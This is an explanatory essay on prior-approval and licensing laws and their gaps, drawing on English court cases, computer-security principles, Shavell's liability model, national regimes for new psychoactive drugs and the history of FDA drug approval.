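# Laws that forbid by default: prior approval, licensing and whether they could govern people who act through AI

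## What it means to forbid by default

In most areas of life, an act is lawful unless a law forbids it. A law that forbids by default reverses this within a defined field, where an act is unlawful unless an authority has approved it. In the United States, for example, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, and nobody may run a nuclear power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The ordinary rule still holds outside such fields, so a country can have many of these laws while its citizens do most things without asking permission.

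Forbidding by default is attractive mainly because it promises to prevent loopholes, which are ways to do what legislators meant to prevent without breaking the text they wrote. If everything in the field is unlawful until somebody approves it, a case that the drafters never thought of is unlawful too. Critics have long objected that an authority can wrongly approve something harmful or useless, or block or delay something good by wrongly refusing it. It can also fall into regulatory capture, serving the interests of those it regulates, or of another narrow group, instead of the public.

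An obedient AI, meaning a system that reliably does whatever its principal (the person or organisation instructing it) tells it to do, could easily search a whole body of law for a case the drafters missed, which makes such gaps matter more. Whether requiring prior approval would prevent this depends on how approval laws work and where they have gaps of their own.

### The ordinary rule

An English case about a tapped telephone is a stark example of permission by default. In 1978 James Malone, an antique dealer, learned during his trial for handling stolen goods that a police officer's notebook contained details of one of his telephone conversations. The prosecution accepted that the call had been intercepted under a warrant from the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for the police. Malone sued, and in February 1979 Sir Robert Megarry, a senior High Court judge, dismissed his claim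 in *Malone v Commissioner of the Police for the Metropolis (No 2)*.

Malone argued, among other things, that tapping telephones was unlawful because no statute gave anyone the power to do it, and neither did the common law, the rules judges build up case by case. He was in effect asking for prohibition by default, at least where the state was acting. Megarry rejected the argument. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Malone v. The United Kingdom* (1984), which sets out his reasoning at length, quotes him as holding that tapping was lawful "simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful".

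He had first considered each possible prohibition. The tapping was not trespass, because Post Office staff made the recordings on Post Office premises. Malone had no property right in words travelling along a wire. The Post Office owed its subscribers no duty of confidence, English law contained no general right of privacy, and the European Convention on Human Rights was not then part of English law. Since he found no law against it, the tapping was lawful.

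Megarry took no pleasure in the result. He said that the subject "cries out for legislation", and he thought only Parliament could create the offices and safeguards that a proper system would need. According to Hansard (1979), the record of parliamentary debates, a speaker in the House of Commons drew the practical conclusion five weeks later that the police and the security services did not have to ask the Home Secretary for a warrant if they did not want to. In 1984 the European Court of Human Rights held, in *Malone v The United Kingdom*, that English law on the point fell short of the minimum protection that the rule of law requires.

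A clause almost unchanged since 1710 made it an offence for a Post Office official to open a letter contrary to his duty, except on the written warrant of a Secretary of State. But Megarry accepted the government's argument that tapping a telephone call was lawful with or without a warrant.

### Approval, notice, registration and liability

Prior approval is a decision that an authority must make before an act or product may go ahead. A licence is an approval that the authority gives to a person or organisation, usually with conditions, and can withdraw. Other legal tools look similar because they also involve sending forms to an authority. The quickest way to distinguish them from prior approval and licensing is to check whether the act or product may go ahead if the authority does nothing.

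| Tool | What the actor must do first | If the authority does nothing | When anyone judges the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Apply, and wait for a yes | The act stays unlawful | Before the act |
| Notification rule | Tell the authority | The act may go ahead | Before or after, if the authority chooses to look |
| Registration | Enter a name or product on a list | The act may go ahead once the entry exists | Usually later, through inspection |
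| Liability after the fact | Nothing | The act may go ahead | After harm, if someone sues |

A statute's label does not always match how the law works. Some approval laws treat the regulator's silence after a deadline as consent, so they work much like a notification rule with a waiting period.

*Director of Public Prosecutions v. Bhagwan* (1970), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, shows how much depends on what the law provides when no official has made a decision. Britain had two immigration regimes in the 1960s. Under the Aliens Order 1953, an alien could not land without an immigration officer's leave, and had to land at an approved port unless an officer allowed another place. Under an Act of 1962, an officer could refuse entry to Commonwealth citizens only after examining them, and had to begin the examination within 24 hours of their landing.

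Dharam Singh Bhagwan, an Indian citizen, did not have the employment voucher that would have helped him get past an immigration officer. In 1967 he arranged for a small vessel to land him on a deserted beach. He met no officer within 24 hours, so he gained the right to stay permanently. An alien would have broken the law just by landing there.

The prosecution conceded that Bhagwan's landing was no offence under the Act and charged him instead with conspiring to evade immigration control. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock, with whom the other four judges agreed, held that people commit no crime by doing lawful acts that frustrate what Parliament hoped to achieve. Otherwise, he wrote, "freedom under the law would be but an empty phrase". He also pointed out that the drafters of the 1962 Act had the Aliens Order as a model but, instead of following it, left the Home Secretary to post officers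 where immigrants would arrive. In 1968 Parliament made landings like Bhagwan's an offence.

So under the 1962 Act the matter was settled in the newcomer's favour if officials did nothing for a day, whereas under the Aliens Order it never was, however long they waited. Likewise, under any law that requires approval, an authority that takes four years over an application has in effect refused it for four years, and it need not have given a reason.

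Forbidding by default also moves the burden of proof. Under permission by default, a prosecutor or claimant has to find a rule, show that it covers the act and prove the facts, and if the evidence is thin the actor wins. Under prohibition by default, the applicant has to persuade the authority that the act or product meets the standard, generally with evidence the applicant has paid for, and thin evidence means no approval. This shift in who must prove safety or merit need not affect the presumption of innocence, since the state can still carry the burden in a trial for acting without approval. But the state has to prove only that the act fell within the field and that no approval existed, not that the act caused harm.

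### The four parts of an approval law

Every approval law has a scope clause, a standard the applicant must meet and a sanction, and it usually has some exemptions. The old regime for letters, though small, shows how much each part matters.

The scope clause defines which acts or products need approval. In the Post Office Act 1953, it covered any "postal packet" in the post. The definition named letters, postcards, newspapers, parcels and telegrams, among other things, and also included every packet or article "transmissible by post". Drafters often name the cases they know and then add general words to cover those they do not. General words also have limits, and these did not cover telephone conversations, however similar the intrusion might seem to the person whose words the police were reading.

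The standard is the test that the authority applies. Parliament had written none into the clause on letters. The test for police warrants, for both post and telephone, came from the government's own practice, which a 1980 White Paper described. The offence had to be "really serious", ordinary investigation had to have failed or be unlikely to succeed, and there had to be good reason to expect an arrest and conviction. "Serious" roughly meant an offence for which a first offender could expect three years in prison, or a lesser one that involved many people or likely violence. In April 1982 the Home Secretary told Parliament that he would extend this definition to offences with very large financial rewards, which he could do without a new Act. An authority that sets its own standard can loosen or tighten it as it likes, so anyone who wants more or fewer approvals has reason to try to change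 the standard.

Exemptions free some of the cases a law covers from approval, or send them through a lighter procedure. They typically cover small quantities, products already on sale when the law took effect, and products that closely resemble ones the authority has already approved. Legislators have decent reasons for them, mainly that the authority would otherwise have too many trivial applications to handle. But an exemption also restores permission by default for whatever falls within it, which gives people an incentive to make their cases fit.

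The sanction is the penalty for acting without approval. For the postal official, it was a criminal conviction. If the penalty is a fine smaller than the profit, or if violations are rarely detected, a business can treat the penalty as an ordinary cost.

### The argument "by construction"

Advocates of prohibition by default say that it removes most loopholes by construction, that is, through the form of the rule and without any special foresight in the drafting. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

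1. Legislators write rules in advance and cannot foresee every variant of what they want to stop.
2. Under permission by default, a variant that they miss is lawful, so whoever finds one gains from it.
3. Under prohibition by default, a variant that they miss inside the field is unlawful, because nobody has approved it.
4. So inside the field, finding a case that the drafters failed to foresee gains the finder nothing.

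Given the definitions, this is hard to fault, but the conclusion concerns only one kind of failure, the omission from a list. To conclude that harmful things will not happen, one must also assume that the scope clause covers the harmful variants, that no exemption excludes them, that the authority refuses them when someone applies, and that people without approval refrain from acting. Whether these assumptions hold can vary with the law and the authority.

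Suppose that a product can take 10,000 forms and that the legislature has the time and knowledge to ban 100 of them by name. Under permission by default, the other 9,900 stay lawful. If the legislature banned another 100 every year, it would need 99 more years to finish, and it would finish only if nobody invented a new form. Under prohibition by default, none of the 10,000 is lawful until the authority approves it. An exemption for 2% of the forms would make 200 lawful again, twice as many as the original list banned.

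Two hundred exempt forms is probably a small number for ordinary users, but for someone looking for a loophole, the number matters less than which forms are exempt. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 forms are harmful. A ban that names 100 of them leaves 400 lawful. If the 2% exemption were drawn at random, it would contain about ten harmful forms, far fewer than 400. But the chance that it would contain none is only about three in 100,000, and a determined searcher needs just one. Real exemptions are not drawn at random, and careful drafters can do far better than chance by exempting only forms that they understand well. They have to, because some people will search the exemption for harmful forms.

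The drawback is that the 9,500 harmless forms in this example are also unlawful until somebody applies and the authority approves them. An authority that could decide 100 applications a year would need a century to review every form. In practice many makers would never apply, and the public would never hear of their ideas.

### The same choice in computer security

Engineers who design shared computers face a version of this problem, and they long ago settled on refusing access unless some rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls this principle "fail-safe defaults" and credits it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. It is one of the tutorial's eight design principles for protecting stored information.

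Part of their reasoning is the argument from foresight again. The designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and it is safer to refuse access to those. They also argue that mistakes are easier to notice when the default is refusal. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person will soon complain, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

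The point about complaints applies only partly to law. A company that is wrongly refused will protest, but the people who would have benefited from its product may not know they have lost anything, so the authority may hear about only part of the harm its mistakes cause. A wrong refusal on a computer is also usually easy to correct, while correcting one in law may take years.

A larger difference is in enforcement. Saltzer and Schroeder paired the safe default with what they called complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every object, so the computer can stop a user from opening a file. An alien who came ashore where Bhagwan did would have been in breach of the Aliens Order, but no mechanism would have stopped him from landing. Prohibition by default in law changes the consequences for the person who gets caught, and it does little more unless somebody checks.

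### When to act before the harm

A legislature could also leave people free to act and make them pay for any damage they cause. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four things that affect the choice between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those who do harm could pay for it in full, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. He thought actual practice fitted these conditions fairly well, with liability governing the typical accident and regulation doing much to control serious hazards to health and the environment.

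The direction in which the conditions push comes out in a companion paper. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considered a party that spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and the accident does harm h. Society does best when the party minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A party that faces only liability minimises something else:

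x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that someone sues and y is what the party owns. If a firm with assets of 10 million could cause harm of 100 million, and victims would sue half the time, its expected bill for an accident is 5 million, so it will take only the care appropriate to a harm one-twentieth as large.

Regulation avoids this weakness because a party must meet the required level of care before it may engage in the activity, whatever its assets and whether or not anyone would sue. Its own weakness is that the authority in the model knows how harm varies across parties but not which parties are riskier. It therefore sets one standard to suit the average, and low-risk parties take too much care while high-risk parties take too little. Shavell showed that liability alone is best when victims always sue and everyone can pay, and that regulation alone suffices when suits are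 rare enough or assets small enough. Between those extremes, the best policy uses both, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because the threat of a lawsuit leads riskier parties to exceed it.

This is a case for acting before the harm, and it supports prior approval only indirectly. The regulation in the model is a uniform standard, and nobody examines applications one by one. The model also counts only the cost of care and the cost of accidents, so it leaves out delay and paperwork. Case-by-case approval can be seen as an attempt to get the information that the model's authority lacks, by making each party reveal how dangerous it is before it starts. Its success therefore depends heavily on how accurate that information is, and the parties have a reason to understate the danger.

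### Five ways around

An approval law still leaves five ways to do what it is meant to stop. Only the first two below are loopholes in the strict sense.

- Falling outside the scope. The actor changes the product, or its description, until the scope clause no longer covers it. If the drafters marked the edge of the field with a list, all the old trouble with lists comes back at the edge.
- Using an exemption. The actor stays inside the field but fits the product to a class that the law releases or treats lightly. How much this matters depends on the size of the class and on who checks that a product belongs in it.
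- Shaping the evidence. The authority usually decides on a file that the applicant has assembled, and the applicant chooses which studies to run and how to present them. Persistence helps as well. If an authority wrongly approved 2% of harmful applications, and its errors were independent of one another, an applicant who filed 50 harmful variants would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.
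- Influencing the authority. An applicant who cannot meet the standard can try to change it, or to change the people who apply it, their budget, or the legislators above them. Saltzer and Schroeder described the equivalent for computers. To find out whether a user could ever read a file, one has to check who has access now, then who can alter the access rules, then who can alter the rules about altering them, and so on upwards.
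- Ignoring the law or moving abroad. Some people will act without approval and count on nobody noticing, or on the penalty being bearable. Others will go to a country that asks for no approval and, where the product travels easily, supply their old customers from there.

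## New psychoactive drugs: banned lists, blanket bans and an approval scheme

Chemists design new psychoactive drugs to imitate cannabis, ecstasy, cocaine or opioids without using any of the substances that drug laws name. Governments have tried to control these drugs with lists of banned substances, formulas that describe whole families of molecules, and bans on almost everything that affects the mind. New Zealand also set up an approval scheme that let sellers offer such drugs once they had shown them to be low-risk.

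New psychoactive drugs began to appear in Britain in the mid-2000s as "legal highs". People bought them online or in head shops, which sell recreational drugs and the equipment for using them. *Banning Psychoactive Substances* (2015), an editorial in the journal *EBioMedicine*, described sellers passing them off as plant food, bath salts or incense, labelled "not for human consumption". According to the editorial, roughly one new drug had appeared each week since the late 2000s.

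### Why lists and formulas fell behind

Britain's main drug law, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, permits any drug by default until it is listed. Listing a drug requires evidence of harm, which an expert body called the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs has to prepare. *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (Deen, Claridge and colleagues, 2021) describes how underground chemists made small changes to a drug's molecule and had a legal replacement under way before the ban arrived.

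Small changes to a molecule are enough to get around a ban because a name on a list covers one exact molecule, while the brain's receptors respond to many molecules of roughly the right shape. The replacement can also be worse than the original. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) gives the example of ketamine, an anaesthetic that Britain brought under the Act in 2006. Sellers then marketed methoxetamine and a group of drugs called diphenidines as legal substitutes, and these were stronger and lasted longer.

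The usual remedy is a generic definition, which describes a core structure and the places where a chemist might attach something to it, and bans every molecule that fits. Britain had used one since 1977 for the phenethylamines, the family that includes amphetamine and ecstasy. From 2009 it added others, including ones for synthetic cannabinoids, which act on the same receptors as cannabis, and for cathinones, a family of stimulants. Drafters have to limit how broad these definitions are, because a family can also include useful drugs, such as the antidepressant bupropion, which is a cathinone like the banned stimulant mephedrone.

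Germany's experience shows what happens at the edge of a formula. German prosecutors had for a time pursued sellers of synthetic cannabinoids under the law on medicines, until the European Court of Justice held in July 2014 that these drugs were not medicines in the relevant sense. In November 2016 Germany brought in a new law that banned three families by formula. Kühnl, Aydin and colleagues (2022), in *Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level*, traced what followed:

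- Chemists brought out Cumyl-PeGaClone, a synthetic cannabinoid that the formula did not cover. Germany banned it by name in July 2018 and widened the formula in July 2019.
- In August 2019 a herbal mixture turned up that contained Cumyl-CBMICA. The formula covered side chains with rings of five to seven atoms, and this one had a ring of four.
- An amendment of July 2020 covered rings of four and, with some foresight, rings of three. That same month, a test purchase turned up a compound whose carbon ring hung from the rest of the molecule by an extra linking group, which the formula did not allow for.
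- An amendment of July 2021 closed that gap, and more new compounds appeared shortly afterwards.

The formulas had some effect. Kühnl and colleagues report that seizures suggested fewer new drugs fell outside the law, and that no new variants of the phenethylamines or cathinones appeared in the first two years or so. But the 193 drug users, addiction workers and law enforcement officials they interviewed mostly expected producers to keep making new drugs to get around the law, and some users said that the milder drugs had vanished, leaving only very strong ones. Surveys of German adults found that 0.9% had used a new drug in the past year in both 2015 and 2018.

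In November 2011 Britain also introduced temporary class drug orders, which shortened the delay by letting ministers ban a drug while the council was still gathering evidence. An order still had to identify the compound and rest on some preliminary evidence of harm, so the authorities could not act until a drug was on sale and they knew about it.

### Britain's blanket ban

The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which took effect on 26 May 2016, reversed the default by covering any substance that stimulates or depresses brain function. Under the bill that became the Act, it was enough that the substance "affects the person's mental functioning or emotional state". Making, supplying or importing such a substance is an offence, whatever its chemical structure and whether or not anyone has shown it to be harmful. Food, alcohol and medicines are exempt, since the Act would otherwise have banned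 many everyday products.

The Act left possession for personal use lawful, although someone who ordered a drug from a foreign website could be guilty of importing it. Its penalties are generally lighter than those of the 1971 Act. The 2016 Act bans a drug from the day it appears, while officials collect the evidence for listing it under the 1971 Act.

The Act forbids by default but set up no authority to which the maker of a recreational drug could apply for approval, so a new drug that fits none of the exemptions stays unlawful however safe it may be. Some critics thought the definition absurdly wide and pointed out that, read literally, it might cover flowers, perfume and church incense. The *EBioMedicine* editorial raised the concern that such laws would deter research. It noted that work on LSD as an aid to psychotherapy had almost ended in the 1970s, when new laws made the drug nearly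 impossible for scientists to get.

The definition also has the opposite weakness. A drug that affects the mind falls under the Act even if nobody has studied it, but a prosecutor has to prove that effect, and there may be no evidence for a new molecule. Rock and colleagues found the stimulant phenylpiracetam in one person who had died. They concluded that the Act could not be taken to ban it because nobody had formally tested whether it was psychoactive, though it was known to act on receptors in the nervous system. Similar questions, such as whether an indirect effect on the nervous system counts, have prolonged court cases.

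### Deaths before and after the ban

The ban ended open retail sale almost at once. Head shops closed or stopped selling the drugs, British websites could no longer legally offer them, and the trade moved to street dealers and the darknet, where sellers hide their identity.

To find out whether fewer people died, Deen and colleagues used a national database of drug deaths to which coroners report voluntarily. It covered 75 of the 93 coroners' areas in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. They searched the three years before and the three years after 26 May 2016 for cases in which a post-mortem test had found a psychoactive drug that neither the 1971 Act nor a temporary order had controlled by that date.

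The paper found 91 deaths involving new psychoactive drugs before the Act and 202 after it. It gives the increase as 222%, but 202 is 222% of 91, so the increase is about 122%. Over the same period, other drug deaths in the database rose by 8%, from 5,269 to 5,691. The changes differed greatly by type of drug. The table counts detections, so a person who had taken two new drugs is counted twice.

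| Type of new drug | Detections in the three years before | Detections in the three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cannabinoids | 38 | 157 |
| Sedatives and anti-anxiety drugs | 39 | 76 |
| Stimulants | 36 | 8 |
| Opioids | 5 | 2 |
| Hallucinogens | 1 | 1 |

Two compounds account for the whole rise in synthetic cannabinoids. Detections of 5F-MDMB-PINACA rose from 4 to 89 and those of AB-FUBINACA from 2 to 39, while combined detections of the others fell slightly. Most of the rise in sedatives came from etizolam, which rose from 17 detections to 60.

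The average age of those who died also rose, from 34 to 38, and the share who were homeless rose from 2% to 12%. Of the 91 people who died before the Act, 19 had no history of drug abuse, compared with 14 of the 202 who died afterwards. Deaths among newcomers therefore fell slightly while the total more than doubled. This is roughly what one would expect if closing the shops put off casual buyers but did little to stop people whom dealers could reach directly. Synthetic cannabinoids also appeal to homeless people and prisoners for reasons unrelated to their legal status. They are cheap and strong, have little smell, and do not show up in standard drug tests.

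Some stimulant users may have gone back to older drugs. Deaths with cocaine present rose by 78%, from 1,346 to 2,393, as detections of new stimulants fell. Deen and colleagues think the Act may have contributed. But cocaine also became cheaper and purer in those years, and in Rock and colleagues' longer study of the same database, cocaine detections had already risen from 335 in 2013 to 502 in 2015, before the Act.

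It is hard to say how much of the rise from 91 to 202 reflects the Act, or even a real rise in deaths. Laboratories became better at finding new drugs and coroners asked for the tests more often, so some of the extra deaths were probably of a kind that earlier tests had missed. The comparison with other drug deaths allows for changes in how much coroners reported, but not for better tests. The count also left out any drug that Britain had controlled before the Act, including some that had been common legal highs a year or two earlier. Two of the omitted drugs, the stimulants ethylphenidate and methiopropamine, account for 36 detections in 2014 and 28 in 2015 in the longer study, so including them would make the rise smaller.

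### Controls in Britain and controls in China

Rock and colleagues extended the record to cover 2007 to 2022 and asked whose laws the declines had followed. Almost nobody makes these drugs in Britain, and China has long been a main source. The researchers took deaths in which tests had found opioids, stimulants or cannabinoids, sorted the new drugs by the date China had controlled them, and compared the yearly counts with the dates of British, Chinese and United Nations controls.

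Britain had usually acted first, but detections tended to fall after China acted. In October 2015 China controlled 116 new drugs, including 30 stimulants that had appeared in the British deaths. The 1971 Act already covered 22 of the 30, yet detections dropped considerably only after China's decision. The pattern was clearer with synthetic cannabinoids. The 2016 Act covered them all, but detections rose to 87 in 2018 and 112 in 2021. China banned many families of them by formula in May 2021, and detections fell to 14 in 2022.

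Rock and colleagues' analysis is descriptive, with no statistical tests, because different countries' laws came too close together in time to separate their effects. The British blanket ban, for example, followed China's first large ban by only seven months. The pattern also has exceptions. Detections of AB-FUBINACA rose after China controlled it in 2015, four fentanyl-type opioids that China banned the same year stayed on the British market until 2021, and some stimulants had faded well before China acted.

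These drugs also come and go quickly without bans. If a government bans a drug near its peak, detections will probably fall soon afterwards whether or not the ban works. The total for a whole class is therefore better evidence than the record of any single compound, and for synthetic cannabinoids the total collapsed only in 2022. That is consistent with China's ban having a strong effect, but it is one year of data, and the study does not account separately for India, a growing producer.

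Two new synthetic cannabinoids found in the 2022 deaths fell outside even the Chinese ban. CHPIATA had a different chemical link in the middle of the molecule. ADB-INACA lacked the usual "tail", which also put it outside the British formulas. Rock and colleagues considered ADB-INACA outside the 2016 Act as well, because nobody had yet proved it psychoactive. The two drugs were detected only three times in total, so they had not replaced the banned drugs by the end of 2022. In 2023, however, a group of potent opioids called nitazenes spread through Britain, and both countries banned that family by formula in 2025.

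### The more favourable Irish record

Ireland banned the supply of new psychoactive drugs in 2010, six years before Britain, and its law also defined them by their effect on the mind. Kühnl and colleagues cite two studies by Smyth and colleagues, from 2017 and 2019, which found that the law was accompanied by a decline in disorders from the use of new drugs and in drug-related psychiatric admissions. They also cite Kavanagh and Power, who reported in 2014 that Irish vendors had reacted by replacing the contents of their products with substances the law did not control.

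The Irish and British findings may not conflict. Psychiatric admissions and use disorders probably include many young people who bought from a shop because it was there, and closing shops should affect them most. Deaths are concentrated among people with long histories of drug use, who already have dealers. The Irish figures are before-and-after comparisons, so fashion or the economy could explain part of the decline. At most, they suggest that a blanket ban can reduce harm where open sale was creating new users.

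### New Zealand's approval scheme

Before the law changed, an estimated 3,000 to 4,000 outlets in New Zealand sold 200 to 300 legal highs, according to a ministerial statement in Scoop's *Five Harmful Psychoactive Products off Shelves*. In July 2013 the country adopted a true system of prior approval with New Zealand Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013*.

Its scope clause covers any substance or device that can induce a psychoactive effect "by any means". It excludes drugs that other laws already control, as well as medicines, herbal remedies, dietary supplements, food, alcohol and tobacco. To be approved, a product must pose "no more than a low risk of harm" to its users. An expert committee weighs matters such as toxicity, the risk of dependence and the product's appeal to vulnerable people, and advises the authority, the Director-General of Health. If the authority is satisfied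 that the risk is low, it must approve the product. If it cannot satisfy itself either way, it must refuse.

Besides product approval, the Act requires separate licences for importing, manufacturing, research and selling. An individual who makes or imports a psychoactive substance without a licence faces up to two years in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to 500,000 New Zealand dollars. Refused applicants can appeal to an independent committee, and from there to the High Court on questions of law. To encourage firms to pay for research, the Act protects their confidential data for five years from being used to support rivals' applications.

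No product could meet the new standard on the first day, so the Act allowed interim approvals and licences until the full rules were ready. These exempted part of the existing market and shrank it sharply, to 41 products in fewer than 170 outlets. The authority refused six products in September 2013 (Scoop, *Authority refuses approval for six psychoactive products*, 2013). Five more lost their interim approval in the first nine months because of evidence from the national poisons centre and the centre that monitors adverse reactions.

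The remaining products were not obviously safe. According to the Ministry of Health's *Interim product approvals*, at least two of those with interim approval, Apocalypse and Outbreak, contained AB-FUBINACA, one of the two compounds behind the rise in British deaths. The risk depends on dose, and the British deaths do not prove that the New Zealand products would have killed anyone, but the products received interim approval before anybody knew much about their long-term risks.

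On 27 April 2014 Peter Dunne, the associate health minister, announced that the government would revoke all the interim approvals. An amendment that Parliament passed on 8 May took every product off the market, stopped the authority from processing applications until regulations were in force, and barred the expert committee from relying on animal tests. *U-turn in New Zealand legal highs regulations* (2014), published by IDPC, an international network of drug-policy groups, estimated that no product could be on sale again for at least 12 to 18 months. The regulations came into force on 3 November 2014.

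Animal evidence can count only against a product. The committee may consider an animal trial only if it took place overseas and shows that the product poses more than a low risk, and an applicant may not submit animal results at all. Yet the Ministry of Health describes the approval process as similar to the one for medicines, whose makers normally test a new compound on animals before giving it to people. An applicant has to establish toxicity, dependence and the other risks by other means, and a cautious committee may well find that evidence insufficient.

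Approval is also expensive. An application costs 175,000 New Zealand dollars, and an approved product carries an annual levy of 88,000. A product that stayed on sale for five years would therefore cost 615,000 in official charges, before any spending on trials. The ministry expects the first approval to come at least two years after an application.

In February 2024 New Zealand's Ministry of Health reported that there were no approved products and that it had received no applications for one. In 2026 the ministry's *Psychoactive substance licence applications* listed only two universities and a public science institute, all licensed to import and do research. Nobody held or was seeking a licence to manufacture or sell. In July 2022, New Zealand Police (2022) were still using a manual that predicted no approvals until at least 2018, "likely longer".

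The lack of applications makes it hard to say which obstacle matters most. The fee and the rule on animals are the obvious candidates, but the events of 2014 probably deterred firms too. A firm considering years of trials would know that Parliament had cancelled every existing approval within ten months of creating the scheme. The New Zealand Drug Foundation's *Our psycho psychoactive legislation*, written after the amendment, expected that some of the industry would be prepared to follow the Act's rules, but asked whether the law had a viable future "given the turn in the political mood". Politicians changed the authority's rules before the firms it regulated had much chance to capture it.

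New Zealand's law originally aimed to replace dangerous drugs with safer ones, which is why reformers abroad took such an interest. With no approved products, it works much like the British ban, apart from its licences for researchers, and users who still want synthetic cannabinoids buy them illegally. In July 2018 the coroner advised that 40 to 45 deaths since June 2017 provisionally appeared to be due to these drugs. In a country of about five million people, that is eight or nine deaths per million in little more than a year. The worst year in the British figures, 2021, had fewer than two detections per million people. British reporting is voluntary and British laboratories often did not test for these drugs, so the true gap may be smaller. It is impossible to tell how many of those who died would have chosen an approved product instead.

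The scheme also left a gap for products with more than one use. The Act applies to substances supplied for the "primary purpose" of inducing a psychoactive effect, so sellers of glue or whipped-cream chargers do not have to apply for approval. Nitrous oxide is used both as a drug and to whip cream, and shops sold large canisters of it as cream chargers. Radio New Zealand's *Government cracking down on large nitrous oxide canisters* (2026) explained that enforcement required proof of intent. Reporters visited 16 shops in Auckland in February 2026 and found at least half willing to sell the canisters with almost no checks.

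In April 2026 the government announced that nitrous oxide canisters of more than 10 grams would automatically count as psychoactive substances, however they were labelled. The health ministry had found no caterers who used canisters of that size. The New Zealand Government's *Cracking down on nitrous oxide misuse* (2026) also said that importers would need the Director-General's approval to bring in nitrous oxide in any form. New Zealand had prohibited psychoactive products by default in 2013, but ministers were again naming a particular product to bring it within the law.

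## Drug approval in the United States

New Zealand's procedure for recreational drugs resembles the one most rich countries use for medicines. Regulators have approved thousands of medicines that way. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decided since 1938 which new medicines companies may sell. Congress gave it that power after a disaster and greatly extended it in 1962 after a second one. Since the 1970s, economists have argued about how many useful drugs the extension kept from patients.

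### From honest labels to proof that a drug works

The first national drug law, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded food, drink and drugs, as Agres recounts in *100 Years*. An amendment in 1912 banned labels that made false claims about cures. New drugs were still allowed by default, so a company could sell one without testing it or asking anyone's permission.

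In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the FDA's chronology of drug law. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that tests found exactly the ingredients the company had stated. Massengill had broken the law only by calling the medicine an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing ethanol.

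Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a manufacturer had to apply to the FDA and show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But according to the FDA's history, an application was approved automatically if the agency did not act within a set period, normally 60 days. Officials therefore had to find a reason to object in time to block a drug. They reviewed about 13,000 applications between 1938 and 1962, according to the trade magazine PharmExec.

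The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Many women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the 60-day review period, so the application was still open in November 1961, when a German doctor connected the drug with the birth defects. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962.

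The FDA never finished reviewing thalidomide, although people often say it rejected the drug. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points this out and argues that the agency would probably have approved the drug in the end. It quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who thought that even the stricter law of 1962 would not have kept thalidomide out. If they are right, Americans escaped because a sceptical official delayed approval, and a stricter legal test would not have protected them.

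The United States did not escape thalidomide entirely, because the 1938 Act let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for research without asking the FDA. Merrell had sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients. The FDA later counted 17 American children with birth defects from the drug.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been pressing for stricter drug laws since 1959, but according to the trade journal PharmTech, his bill was stalled until the public learned about thalidomide. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also set manufacturing standards and required companies to report side effects and get the informed consent of people in trials. They ended automatic approval and made companies go to the FDA before testing a drug on people. The main new requirement, proof of efficacy,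 had little to do with the thalidomide disaster, since the drug worked well as a sedative.

In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to measure the effectiveness of 4,000 drugs already on sale, which the agency had approved on safety alone. By 1984 the agency had found about 2,200 of these products effective and about 1,050 ineffective, a failure rate of nearly a third.

### One drug's route to approval

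Aducanumab, Biogen's antibody against Alzheimer's disease, went through all the main steps and shows how much room for judgement they leave. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains.

Before testing a drug on people, a company must send the FDA its results from animal tests, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold, but an ethics committee must also approve it. The FDA requirement for trials is therefore a notification rule with a waiting period, although the company needs the agency's explicit approval to sell the drug.

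Human trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 looks for side effects and a tolerable dose in perhaps 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work, and at what dose, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand randomly assigned patients.

Biogen's early trials suggested that aducanumab cleared amyloid and might slow mental decline, so the company skipped a separate phase 2. In 2015 it began two identical phase 3 trials with about 3,300 patients in total. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When the remaining data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than those on placebo, but in the other trial the drug had not slowed decline.

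Biogen completed its application in July 2020. The FDA takes 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. It then aims to approve or refuse the drug within ten months, or six if the drug would be a major improvement for a serious disease. Since 1962, missing the deadline has not resulted in automatic approval. If the agency refuses, it sends a "complete response letter" listing what is wrong, and the company can try again.

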